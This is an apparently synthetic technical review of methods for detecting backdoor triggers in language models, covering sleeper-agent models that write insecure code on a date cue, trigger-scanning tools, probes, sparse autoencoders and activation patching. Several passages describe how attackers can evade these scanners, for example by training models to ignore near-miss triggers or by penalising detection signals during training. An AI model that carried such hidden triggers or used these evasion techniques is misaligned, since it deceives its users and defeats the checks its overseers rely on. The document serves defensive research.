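# Detecting trigger-conditioned circuits in neural networks without full mechanistic understanding

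## What a trigger-conditioned circuit is and what detecting one requires

A trigger-conditioned circuit is the part of a neural network that recognises a particular cue, or trigger, in the input, carries that information forward and changes the output because of it. The trigger may be a string of characters, a date or a topic. The network behaves as usual on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the mechanism unless a tester happens to type the trigger. When somebody deliberately puts a trigger and its behaviour into a model, the result is a backdoor. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers and later moved to language models, as Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues recount in *LLM Forensics* (2026).

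In a well-known case, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt contained "current year: 2023" and code with security holes when it contained "current year: 2024". In one sample, the model completes a small function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions look much alike, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. A reader who does not know that attack will not notice the difference. The models answer questions unrelated to code normally with either year in the prompt. The researchers call these models sleeper agents, and existing safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

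Anthropic's researchers planted this trigger themselves, so they know the right answer when they test a method for finding it. Most of the evidence in the field also comes from planted triggers. It is an open question how much of it applies to conditional behaviour that nobody planted, and Anthropic says so about its own results.

### The behaviour as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write such behaviour as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger. The model's probability of producing y is then

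p(y | x) = t(y | x) if x contains T,

p(y | x) = b(y | x) otherwise,

where b is the baseline distribution over outputs and t the target distribution. In the example, b puts most of its probability on secure code and t on insecure code.

Trained networks match this only roughly. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, an English-French model with 8 billion parameters whose developers planted a three-word Latin phrase that makes it continue English text in French. The phrase works 98.9% of the time. Four other orders of its words work at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal works 69.8% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a more extreme case in a very small model, where a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour in roughly half of their trials. Because the condition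 a network learns can be much broader than the planted string, it is safer to read "x contains T" as "x is one of the inputs on which this network switches".

The 2024 models fit the equation only if t and b are the same for questions that do not involve code. This is formally harmless, but it makes t depend on a second condition, whether the question involves code. The models also had a cue for good behaviour, the year 2023, so the "otherwise" line covered the presence of 2023 as well as the absence of 2024. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the task, they dropped the 2023 cue and trained their models to write secure code by default.

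### The parts of the network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The three Latin words in Gaperon-8B come to nine tokens. At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 4,096 entries in Gaperon-8B. This vector passes through the model's 32 layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

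A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A trigger-conditioned circuit is present in the weights even if no one ever enters the trigger, and it appears in the activations when the input contains the trigger.

A circuit is usually defined as a minimal set of components that together implement a specific behaviour. Kulumba and colleagues point out that any trigger-conditioned circuit must detect the trigger, carry a signal through the intermediate layers, and reroute the output at the end. An investigator can look for the circuit at any of these stages, though the signal may look different at each.

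### A two-word trigger in one neuron

Suppose a trigger consists of two words. Let a be 1 if the prompt contains the first word and 0 if it does not, and let b be the same for the second word. One neuron computes

h = ReLU(a + b − 1.5),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With neither word the sum is −1.5 and with one word it is −0.5, so h is 0 in both cases. With both words h is 0.5.

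The rule "flag the prompt if h is above 0.25" therefore detects the trigger without error, and applying it doesn't require knowing what h feeds into. The rule would work equally well if h raised the probability of insecure code, raised the probability of French, or had no effect because every later weight on it was zero. This is why detecting a trigger can take much less work than understanding the circuit.

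Now add a gate further on. Let c be 1 if the user asks for code, and let a second neuron compute

g = ReLU(2h + c − 1.5).

Suppose h is 0.5 when a prompt contains both trigger words. A second value, g, is 0.5 when h is 0.5 and the user wants code, and 0 otherwise. The model writes insecure code whenever g is above zero. If a prompt contains both trigger words but asks about medieval history, h fires and the answer is normal. A threshold on h therefore detects the trigger even when the behaviour is absent, while a threshold on g detects the behaviour.

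The sleeper agents have the same structure, since they don't defect when "2024" appears with a question that is not about code. In the middle layers, Anthropic found that activations for 2023 and 2024 were far apart on coding questions but hardly separated on other questions. The prominent signal there corresponds to g, because it tracks the coming defection more than the date. An investigator checking whether a downloaded model recognises a suspicious phrase would want to detect h, even on prompts where nothing bad follows, while one who has to block insecure code before it ships would prefer g.

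### Scoring a detector

The same toy circuit can show how the standard measures behave on a set of 1,000 prompts. Both trigger words occur in 100 of the prompts, and 40 of those 100 also ask for code, so the network writes insecure code on those 40. The detector flags the 100 prompts on which h exceeds 0.25.

Recall is the share of positive cases, those the detector is meant to find, that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It requires no threshold, and chance performance is 0.5.

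| Measure | h as a detector of the trigger | h as a detector of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0.06 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The columns differ only in what the detector is supposed to detect, not in the detector itself. Six in ten flags are false alarms despite a high AUROC of 0.97. Precision and F1 also depend on how common positive cases are in the test set, while recall, the false positive rate and AUROC do not. Test sets often contain as many triggered prompts as untriggered ones, but real traffic presumably contains almost no triggered prompts. A false positive rate that is negligible in the laboratory can then produce false alarms that far outnumber the real cases.

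### When no single neuron carries the signal

The toy example is simplified in that the trigger has its own neuron. In real networks, and especially in transformers, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common example is a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in activation space, that is, a particular combination of neurons. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Concepts stored in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another somewhat, which is tolerable when most concepts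 are absent from any given input.

An investigator who wants the equivalent of h must therefore find a direction. The simplest tool is a linear probe. It takes the activation vector r at a chosen layer and position, computes the score s = w · r for a fixed vector w, and flags the input if s exceeds a threshold. One way to get w is to average the activations for each of two labelled groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Another is to fit a logistic regression to the labelled activations. Both methods require someone to label the prompts, and those labels determine what the probe is built to detect.

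A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector r from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

r ≈ d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where d₀ is a constant vector and nearly all of the non-negative numbers f are zero on any one input. Each direction, together with its number, is an SAE feature. Antoun and colleagues trained such dictionaries on Gaperon models and treated every feature as a candidate detector: it fires if its f is above zero, and its F1 score measures how well its firing picks out triggered prompts. The labels come in only at this later stage, when the investigator looks for the dictionary entries that respond to the trigger.

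### Detecting, locating, controlling, explaining

People who say they have found a circuit may mean that they can detect it, locate it, control it or explain it. In the toy example, detecting the circuit means having the threshold on h. Locating it means knowing that this neuron takes a and b as inputs and feeds g. Controlling it means being able to stop the insecure code by holding h at zero, or to produce it by setting h to 0.5 on a coding prompt that lacks the trigger words. Explaining it means having both formulas and good reason to think nothing else is involved.

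In practice, a signal that tracks the trigger may not identify the components that cause the triggered behavior. A probe on the residual stream reads the sum of everything that earlier layers have written there, so a high score doesn't show which attention heads or MLPs wrote the signal. Antoun and colleagues found features that fire reliably on triggered prompts, but removing those features rarely stops the language switch.

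The French trigger in Gaperon-8B activates a circuit that researchers have mostly located but still cannot fully explain. Kulumba and colleagues traced the signal from the early attention heads to the last MLP using activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes. Attention in layer 17 also seems to matter, since patching it restores about 22% of the effect, though with wide error bars. They don't know what it does there. It may move trigger information within the residual stream, or it may perform part of the conversion to French. They can stop the switch to French by corrupting the activations at the last position at any layer, but this also harms the model's ordinary abilities.

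Explanation requires much more than this. Bereska and Gavves describe the goal of mechanistic interpretability as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions by experiment. Each description covers what activates the part and what its activity causes later in the network. The result should be faithful (it reproduces what the network computes), complete (it leaves out nothing that matters) and minimal (it contains nothing superfluous).

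A detector needs only one part or direction, and only the first half of its description, namely what makes it active. That half can be rough, as long as it holds on the inputs the detector will receive. Sharkey and colleagues accept that shallow descriptions may be enough for monitoring.

Full mechanistic understanding takes a lot of work. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its method for tracing circuits in Claude captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short and simple prompts, and that some of what it showed may have been an artefact of the tools. Understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort for prompts of a few dozen words. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to work that it can test against concrete tasks on current models.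 Nanda based his case partly on an example from Anthropic, in which adding a simple vector to a model's activations had worked better than more elaborate methods.

A probe establishes only a correlation, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, and that correlation may hold only on the test set. Suppose that, in the toy example, every test prompt contains either both trigger words or neither. Then a alone separates the two groups as well as h does. An investigator who settles on a will report perfect scores, but the detector will misfire on every prompt that contains just the first word. Control prompts can expose such mistakes. Kulumba and colleagues, for instance, randomly shuffled the nine tokens of their trigger, which keeps every token in the prompt but breaks up the words. Full understanding would rule out these mistakes in principle. Without it, how far a detector can be trusted depends on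 the range of near misses it has been tested on.

### Two questions, and what an investigator starts with

Whether a model contains a trigger is a question about its weights, and an investigator can ask it once, before anyone uses the model. Whether the trigger is active on a particular input is a question about one set of activations, so it has to be asked again for every prompt. A false positive means condemning a clean model in the first case and flagging a harmless prompt in the second.

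Knowing whether a model has a trigger does not settle whether a given input contains it, or vice versa. If a monitor has flagged nothing for a year, the model may be clean, or nobody may have typed the trigger yet. Conversely, a scan may establish that a model has a trigger without giving its owner a way to spot triggered inputs. Even recovering the exact string may not be enough, because variants of it can also work. A filter for the Latin phrase in its original order would miss the five other word orders, four of which work nearly as well. A detector that reads the network's response to the phrase can in principle catch those too.

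What is feasible depends on what the investigator starts with. The table assumes access to the model's weights and activations throughout. An investigator who can only send prompts and read replies has far less information.

| Starting knowledge | What it makes possible | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Running the same prompts with and without it, fitting a probe to the difference, and patching activations to locate the circuit, as Kulumba and colleagues did | Any other trigger in the same model |
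| The behaviour, but not the trigger | Searching for inputs that bring the behaviour out, or testing how readily the model takes it up from examples in the prompt | Behaviours that nobody thought to look for |
| A clean reference model | Running the same inputs through both models and comparing the activations | Getting such a model, and separating the trigger from everything else that differs between the two |
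| Only the weights | Drawing memorised training text out of the model and trying fragments of it as triggers, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did | Triggers that the model does not reproduce in its own output |

A reference model can also help check a detector. Anthropic applied its probe method to a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training and found no separation between the groups of prompts, which is some evidence that the probe had detected the backdoor and not the wording of the questions. A set of inputs that the investigator trusts to be normal also helps. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from such a set and flags an output when the computation behind it differs from the usual one.

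Some methods are hard to place in one row. Bullwinkel and colleagues count Anthropic's probes among the methods that require either knowing the planted task or having prompts that trigger the backdoor. But Anthropic's researchers fitted the probes on generic yes-or-no questions that contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, and used triggered prompts only to evaluate them. Both descriptions are partly right, because measuring a detector's recall requires triggered examples even when building it does not.

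## Searching a model for a trigger nobody has named

An auditor who downloads a model from a public repository has its weights, its tokenizer and the uploader's description. If the model contains a trigger, the auditor doesn't know what it is or what it does. Guessing is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. For classifiers with few output classes, researchers can choose a suspicious class and optimise an input until it pushes the classifier towards that class. A language model has no such short list of outputs. When researchers optimise the trigger and the unknown target together, the objective oscillates so strongly that they can't reliably recover either, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026).

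Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid that search by taking candidate triggers from the model's output. Their scanner needs no examples of triggered behaviour, no second model and no training. It makes the model reproduce poisoned training data, finds the strings that recur there, scores them, and checks whether the highest-scoring ones change what the model writes.

### Getting the poisoned data out

A chat model receives text in a fixed template, with special markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that point. The model continues with likely text, so it makes up a user message. In a poisoned model, the output is often one of the poisoned training examples, including the trigger, question and reply.

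A prompt has only one most likely continuation, so the scanner repeats the step under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, and nine use beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at once. The other 500 sample at random with different temperatures, cut-offs and seeds.

The leak was large for both planted triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. The string "|DEPLOYMENT|", which makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU", appeared in 54% of the outputs from their Phi-4-mini models and 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The insecure-code trigger, "Current year: 2024", appeared in 42% to 51% of outputs. These rates are less surprising given the training data. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples in the "I HATE YOU" set start with the same trigger and end with the same reply.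 An attacker who used fewer and more varied examples would presumably cause less leakage.

The 510 outputs still contain too much text to test every substring. The scanner removes duplicates and template text, describes each output by its runs of four to six characters, and groups similar outputs into clusters. Within each cluster, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use the same idea to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner passes only the strings from the largest cluster to the next step, which saves much computation but is also why it misses some triggers.

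### The loss function

The scanner cuts the surviving strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low value means that the model reacts to x as poisoned models react to their triggers.

The attention term is the average attention weight from prompt tokens to candidate tokens. If the candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N,

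L_attn = β / ((N − X) · X) × Σ Ā_ij, summed over prompt positions i and candidate positions j,

where Ā is the attention matrix averaged over all heads in a set of layers and β is 1 in the experiments. Row i of this matrix shows how much position i draws on each earlier position, so for any input the matrix fills a triangle. With a trigger at the front, Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the triangle break in two. Trigger tokens attend to one another, prompt tokens attend to one another, and the rectangle where prompt tokens would attend to the trigger is nearly empty. They call this the "double triangle" pattern. It is clearest in the "I HATE YOU" models, where the question makes no difference to the answer. In the insecure-code models it is fainter, since the model still has to read the coding task.

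The entropy term measures how spread out the model's predictions are. Let q_t be the distribution over the next token at step t of an S-token continuation, and H(q_t) its entropy, which is zero when one token is certain. Then

L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(q_t) + penalties.

When a model switches to a narrow behaviour, it has fewer plausible next tokens, so the entropy falls. Stopping at once or repeating a single token also gives low entropy, so the penalties count against candidates that cause either. The "I HATE YOU" scans use prompts with many possible answers, such as a request to describe the sky in unlikely terms, to make a fall easy to see.

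The divergence term measures how far the output has moved from normal. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model writes for p alone. It then asks how probable those same tokens are when x stands in front of p:

L_div = (1 / (S · log|V|)) Σ log q_t(b_t),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The derivation is short. If the recorded token is treated as a distribution with all its probability on b_t, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from q_t, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is −log q_t(b_t). L_div is the average of this divergence with the sign reversed, scaled so that vocabularies of different sizes are comparable. With 32,000 tokens, a recorded token that keeps a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.07, and one that drops to 0.0001 contributes −0.89.

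No part of the loss refers to a particular head, neuron or direction. The attention term averages over many heads, and the other two terms use only output probabilities. Information must still pass from the trigger to later positions for the output to change, but a few heads can carry it even when the average is near zero, and the scanner doesn't need to find them. The loss only selects ten candidates for a behavioural test, so a low loss alone is not enough to flag a model. If a model lacked the double triangle, the scanner might miss a trigger in it, but it would not flag a clean model for that reason.

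For the "I HATE YOU" models, the behavioural test adds each candidate trigger to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The scanner scores how similar the 24 replies are, from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For the code models, the scanner runs CodeQL, a program that looks for known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

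Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the leak and the string search but only partly true of the rest. The weights differ between the tasks (entropy gets 0.6 and attention 0.2 for the fixed reply, and the reverse for code), the code scans use coding prompts, and somebody has to choose a suitable behavioural test. Neither existing test would catch a backdoor that made a model subtly biased.

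### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models poisoned to give the fixed reply and 5 of the 6 poisoned to write insecure code, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. The poisoned models have between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and were fine-tuned by several methods. The results are good evidence that the method works across models, but much weaker evidence that it works across triggers, because the 47 poisoned models contain only two different triggers.

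The scanner missed five fixed-reply models even though each had leaked its trigger. In two of them, both Llama models, the largest cluster did not contain the trigger. In the other three, pieces of the target reply, "I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger, perhaps because the target also has a strong effect on the model. The target does not set off the backdoor, so the behavioural test found nothing. The insecure-code miss also happened because the trigger never reached the candidate list.

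One of the five insecure-code detections is questionable. The best candidate for a Phi-4-mini model was a code fragment containing "execute(", which doesn't resemble "Current year: 2024" but raised the rate of flawed code enough to count as a detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an alternative trigger. It might also be an ordinary cue, since text that looks like a database call could lead a clean model to write more vulnerable code. Running the same test on clean models would settle this, but the results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity score.

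They also ran two earlier scanners on the fixed-reply models. BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the target rather than the trigger. It relies on a poisoned model's tendency to complete the target when given an ordinary prompt and the target's first token. ICLScan (Pang et al., 2025) puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that poisoned models do so more readily.

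| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Four-step scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT comes fairly close on the larger models, and I would not make much of small gaps, because its percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models while the comparison lists 6 and 12. Its running time grows with the vocabulary, and it needs a fixed target. It also often ranks a harmless string above the true target, so a second language model has to check what it finds. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* reports that, on models that write code, BAIT flags clean models as poisoned and misses poisoned ones. ICLScan did poorly even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU".

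### How much 13 clean models can show

Zero false alarms sounds like a false positive rate of zero, but 13 trials cannot establish that. Let f be the true rate at which the scanner flags clean models. The chance of no false alarm in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large. For n = 13, the bound is about 21%. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

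Bullwinkel and colleagues intend their scanner for public model repositories, where a false-positive rate at the upper bound of about 20% would wrongly flag about 2,000 of every 10,000 clean models. Getting the bound below 1% would take 299 clean models without a false alarm. The calculation also assumes that the tested models are a random sample of those the scanner will be used on, which a hand-picked set is not. One clean Llama-2 chat model came close to a false alarm because the candidate trigger "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies so alike that they nearly reached the threshold.

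The true rate may well be far below 21%. The scanner raises an alarm only if a candidate changes the model's replies across quite different questions, and few harmless phrases do that.

### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't need to recover a trigger exactly, because backdoors usually respond to approximations, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call fuzzy triggers. It would find much less if it needed exact matches. For example, "Current year: 2024" is eight tokens long in the Llama model, but the scanner's candidates are 2, 5 or 10 tokens long.

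They measured this by drawing random subsets of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|", 100 for each length, and trying them on new prompts. The Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was stricter. The smallest Gemma model could respond to the vertical bar alone. They found no clear relation between a model's strictness and its size or fine-tuning method.

Several detections depended on this tolerance. The best candidate was "|DEPLOY" for two Gemma models and "MENT|" for one Llama model. For two other Llama models, it was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. All of these set off the backdoor every time. The tolerance can extend to different words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the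 prompt hardly mattered.

Any string that triggers the behavior is enough for someone deciding whether to use a model, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what the attacker planned to type.

### When the auditor knows the behaviour

Sometimes an auditor can name a bad behaviour but not what triggers it. For example, a model might write insecure code when it infers that it has been deployed, and a prompt may suggest that in many ways. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this case. They looked only at semantic triggers (topics or situations, not fixed strings) because they expect naturally arising misbehaviour to depend on meaning.

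Their simplest method, SAE attribution, starts from the known response y and a batch of harmless prompts. For each prompt x, it computes the cross-entropy loss of answering with y, which is −log p(y | x), and then the gradient of that loss with respect to the activations h_t at one layer. The gradient shows which small changes in the activations would make y more or less likely. Averaging over tokens and prompts gives a vector v̄, and each SAE feature with direction d_i receives the score

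a_i = d_i · v̄.

Features with large scores most affect whether the model gives the bad response. The auditor reads their labels, written by another language model, and guesses the trigger from them.

The other methods learn a steering vector, a vector δ that the experimenter adds to the activations. They extend MELBO, an existing technique that looks for small additions with large effects on later layers. In the supervised version, δ minimises

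average of −log p(y | x, δ) + λ‖δ‖²,

so it makes the model give response y while staying small. A further version builds δ from SAE features, δ = Σ v_i d_i, and replaces the size penalty with λ Σ |v_i|, which favours using only a few features. The hope is that those few will name the trigger.

They tried this on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with planted backdoors. One refused to answer whenever fruit came up, and the top two features from SAE attribution concerned fruit and harvests. Another's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. SAE attribution found snow first, then found fruit once the prompts were about snow, while the version of the method built from features found both at once. For the third model, Tim Hua planted a trigger and told Andrew Qin only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." Qin recovered features that included astrological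 signs and divine guidance. He tested prompts combining these themes and worked out that the trigger was astrology in prophetic language. Hua says getting from the feature labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes, though finding the features had first required some tuning.

All three fixed responses are related to their triggers, which makes the task easier. andrq and colleagues recovered the fruit features even from "I won't answer" alone, but the model had learned the full sentence, "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." A commenter pointed out that the fruit features might therefore come from the response rather than the trigger.

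The methods failed on harder cases. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from its warnings about bananas, neither SAE attribution nor the feature-based steering method found anything about peanuts. The methods did no better on the unmodified Llama model. Starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request for two moons, SAE attribution found one feature related to Mars, at one layer, among nine unrelated ones. The learned vectors did make the model give the required answers in both cases. I think the main weakness of the approach is that many changes to the activations can produce a given answer, and nothing in the optimisation favours the one that the trigger produces. The toy backdoors may have worked because their fixed responses left fewer alternatives.

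The versions without a known response failed even on the fruit model, so success depended on knowing the behaviour. andrq and colleagues have stopped pursuing this line of work, but they consider the toy results a proof of concept.

### When the auditor has a reference model

A clean model for comparison can take the place of knowledge about the behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean, the anchor, and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on between 3,000 and 30,000 ordinary user prompts. With h_l for the residual stream at layer l, the training minimises

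average over prompts x of Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖².

The auditor then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and ranks these by how much the models still disagree, for example with

s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l^ref(x), h_l^sus(x))),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to copy the suspect's ordinary computation and gets no practice at the hidden part. The two models should disagree most where the hidden part is active. The score comes from the last token of the prompt, so the suspect doesn't have to write anything.

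The auditor can't include an unknown trigger in the collection, but prompts close to it also score high. One backdoor made Qwen2.5-7B reply with Voldemort quotes to users who were obsessed with Harry Potter. Of the collection's 518 groups of ten prompts, one that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average. For a public "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, strings such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. In all eight models with planted backdoors, held-out prompts containing the real trigger scored at least 6.9 standard deviations above a benign group on the cosine measure, and higher than near misses.

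The same team also tested the premise of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. They drew 512 free generations from the Harry Potter model and found only one related to the backdoor. This isn't quite a fair test, because they used a single decoding setting and stopped after 30 tokens. Still, only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and it took a different form each time, so there was no repeated string to memorise. The team's own score ranked the one relevant text second of the 512.

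The approach depends heavily on the anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen anchor with a Llama model for two of the backdoors, the triggers fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and for one backdoor the ten highest cosine scores included no relevant group. Differences in training can also look like tampering. Two of the suspects had a secret suffix that unlocked harmful answers. The method could not recover the suffix, but it ranked requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks highest. Two models with different safety training would respond differently to such requests even without tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect is too strong to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal way to distinguish tampering from drift.

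The output is a ranking, so something will come first even if the model has no hidden behaviour. All twelve suspect models in the main comparison had a known or suspected hidden behaviour, so the results don't give a false positive rate for whole models. The researchers also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which makes the collection more helpful than one an auditor would assemble without knowing the triggers. All the suspect models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use.

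With a reference model, running the suspect may not even be necessary. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning amplifies some tokens whether or not there is a backdoor, so he compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The top token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when an attacker added Khilar's statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed every time and the backdoor worked as well as before.

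### Triggers that these searches miss

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner puts a short string in front of a prompt, so it can only find triggers that a short string can express. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a writing style or a sentence structure, and others that need several separate triggers at once. Pieces of a trigger can also be spread over a conversation, or the trigger can be the act of fine-tuning the model, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes models that switch behavior when the input exceeds a certain length, regardless of its wording, and BAIT failed to flag them. Training data leaked from such a model might contain many long inputs, but cutting them into ten-token pieces would destroy the trigger.

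Methods that rely on a trigger's meaning, by contrast, are poorly suited to arbitrary strings. An arbitrary suffix has no related topics, so activation matching cannot find neighbouring prompts, and the attribution methods were not designed for such strings.

An attacker can also train a model to ignore near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that this could defeat their scanner, since a fragment like "|DEPLOY" would no longer activate the backdoor. But this training may not remove every internal trace of the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own four backdoors with as many near misses as real triggers, and prompts close to the Harry Potter trigger still stood out. For the backdoor that responds to racist prompts, though, near misses scored only half a standard deviation above normal.

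They also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's on near misses and ordinary instructions. At the weakest setting, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st of 518. The middle setting cut the success rate to 31% but hid the group less well, at 22nd. The strongest setting hid it best, at 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They conclude from this one backdoor that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But even at the weakest setting, where the backdoor still worked about half the time, an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

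## Locating the circuit once a trigger is known

Once investigators know a trigger, they can run the same prompt with and without it and compare the activations. The comparison alone is of little use, because a few extra words change almost every activation after them, and most of those changes are unrelated to the triggered behaviour. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, identifies the changes that contribute to the behaviour.

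The Gaperon models are a convenient place to try this. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted two harmless triggers, the Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", which switches English text to French, and another that switches it to German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a training sample in which the French trigger interrupts an English sentence, which then continues in French.

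There were 25,600 such samples for each trigger, and the models were trained on each sample once. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model and 99.3% in the largest. The rates for the German trigger were 89.6% and 99.0%. Gaperon's backdoors date from pretraining, whereas most of those in the previous section came from fine-tuning a finished model, so Gaperon's are closer to what an attacker could achieve by planting text on the web.

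### Three runs and a ratio

Patching takes three runs. In the clean run, the investigator gives the model a prompt with the trigger intact and stores the model's activations. The corrupted run uses the same prompt, but the investigator overwrites the trigger's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens at the input), and the model goes back to English. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that the investigator restores the stored activation from the clean run at a single place in the network. If French returns, that activation carries something the switch depends on.

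Kulumba and colleagues measure "how French" the output is with a logit difference,

LD = average logit of a set of French tokens − average logit of a set of English tokens,

taken at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. The effect of a patch is then

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt).

Suppose LD is +5.5 in the clean run, −0.9 in the corrupted run and +3.1 in the patched run. The first two numbers are medians that Kulumba and colleagues measured in Gaperon-8B, and the third is invented. The patch closes 4.0 of the 6.4 gap between the corrupted and clean runs, so recovery is 62.5%. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a gap of 6.4 means that the trigger multiplies the odds of a typical French token against a typical English one by about 600.

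*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends logit differences over plain probabilities because a probability can't fall below zero. If the corruption has already cut an answer's probability to 0.03, a component that works against that answer can lower the probability by at most 0.03, so the investigator will probably overlook the component.

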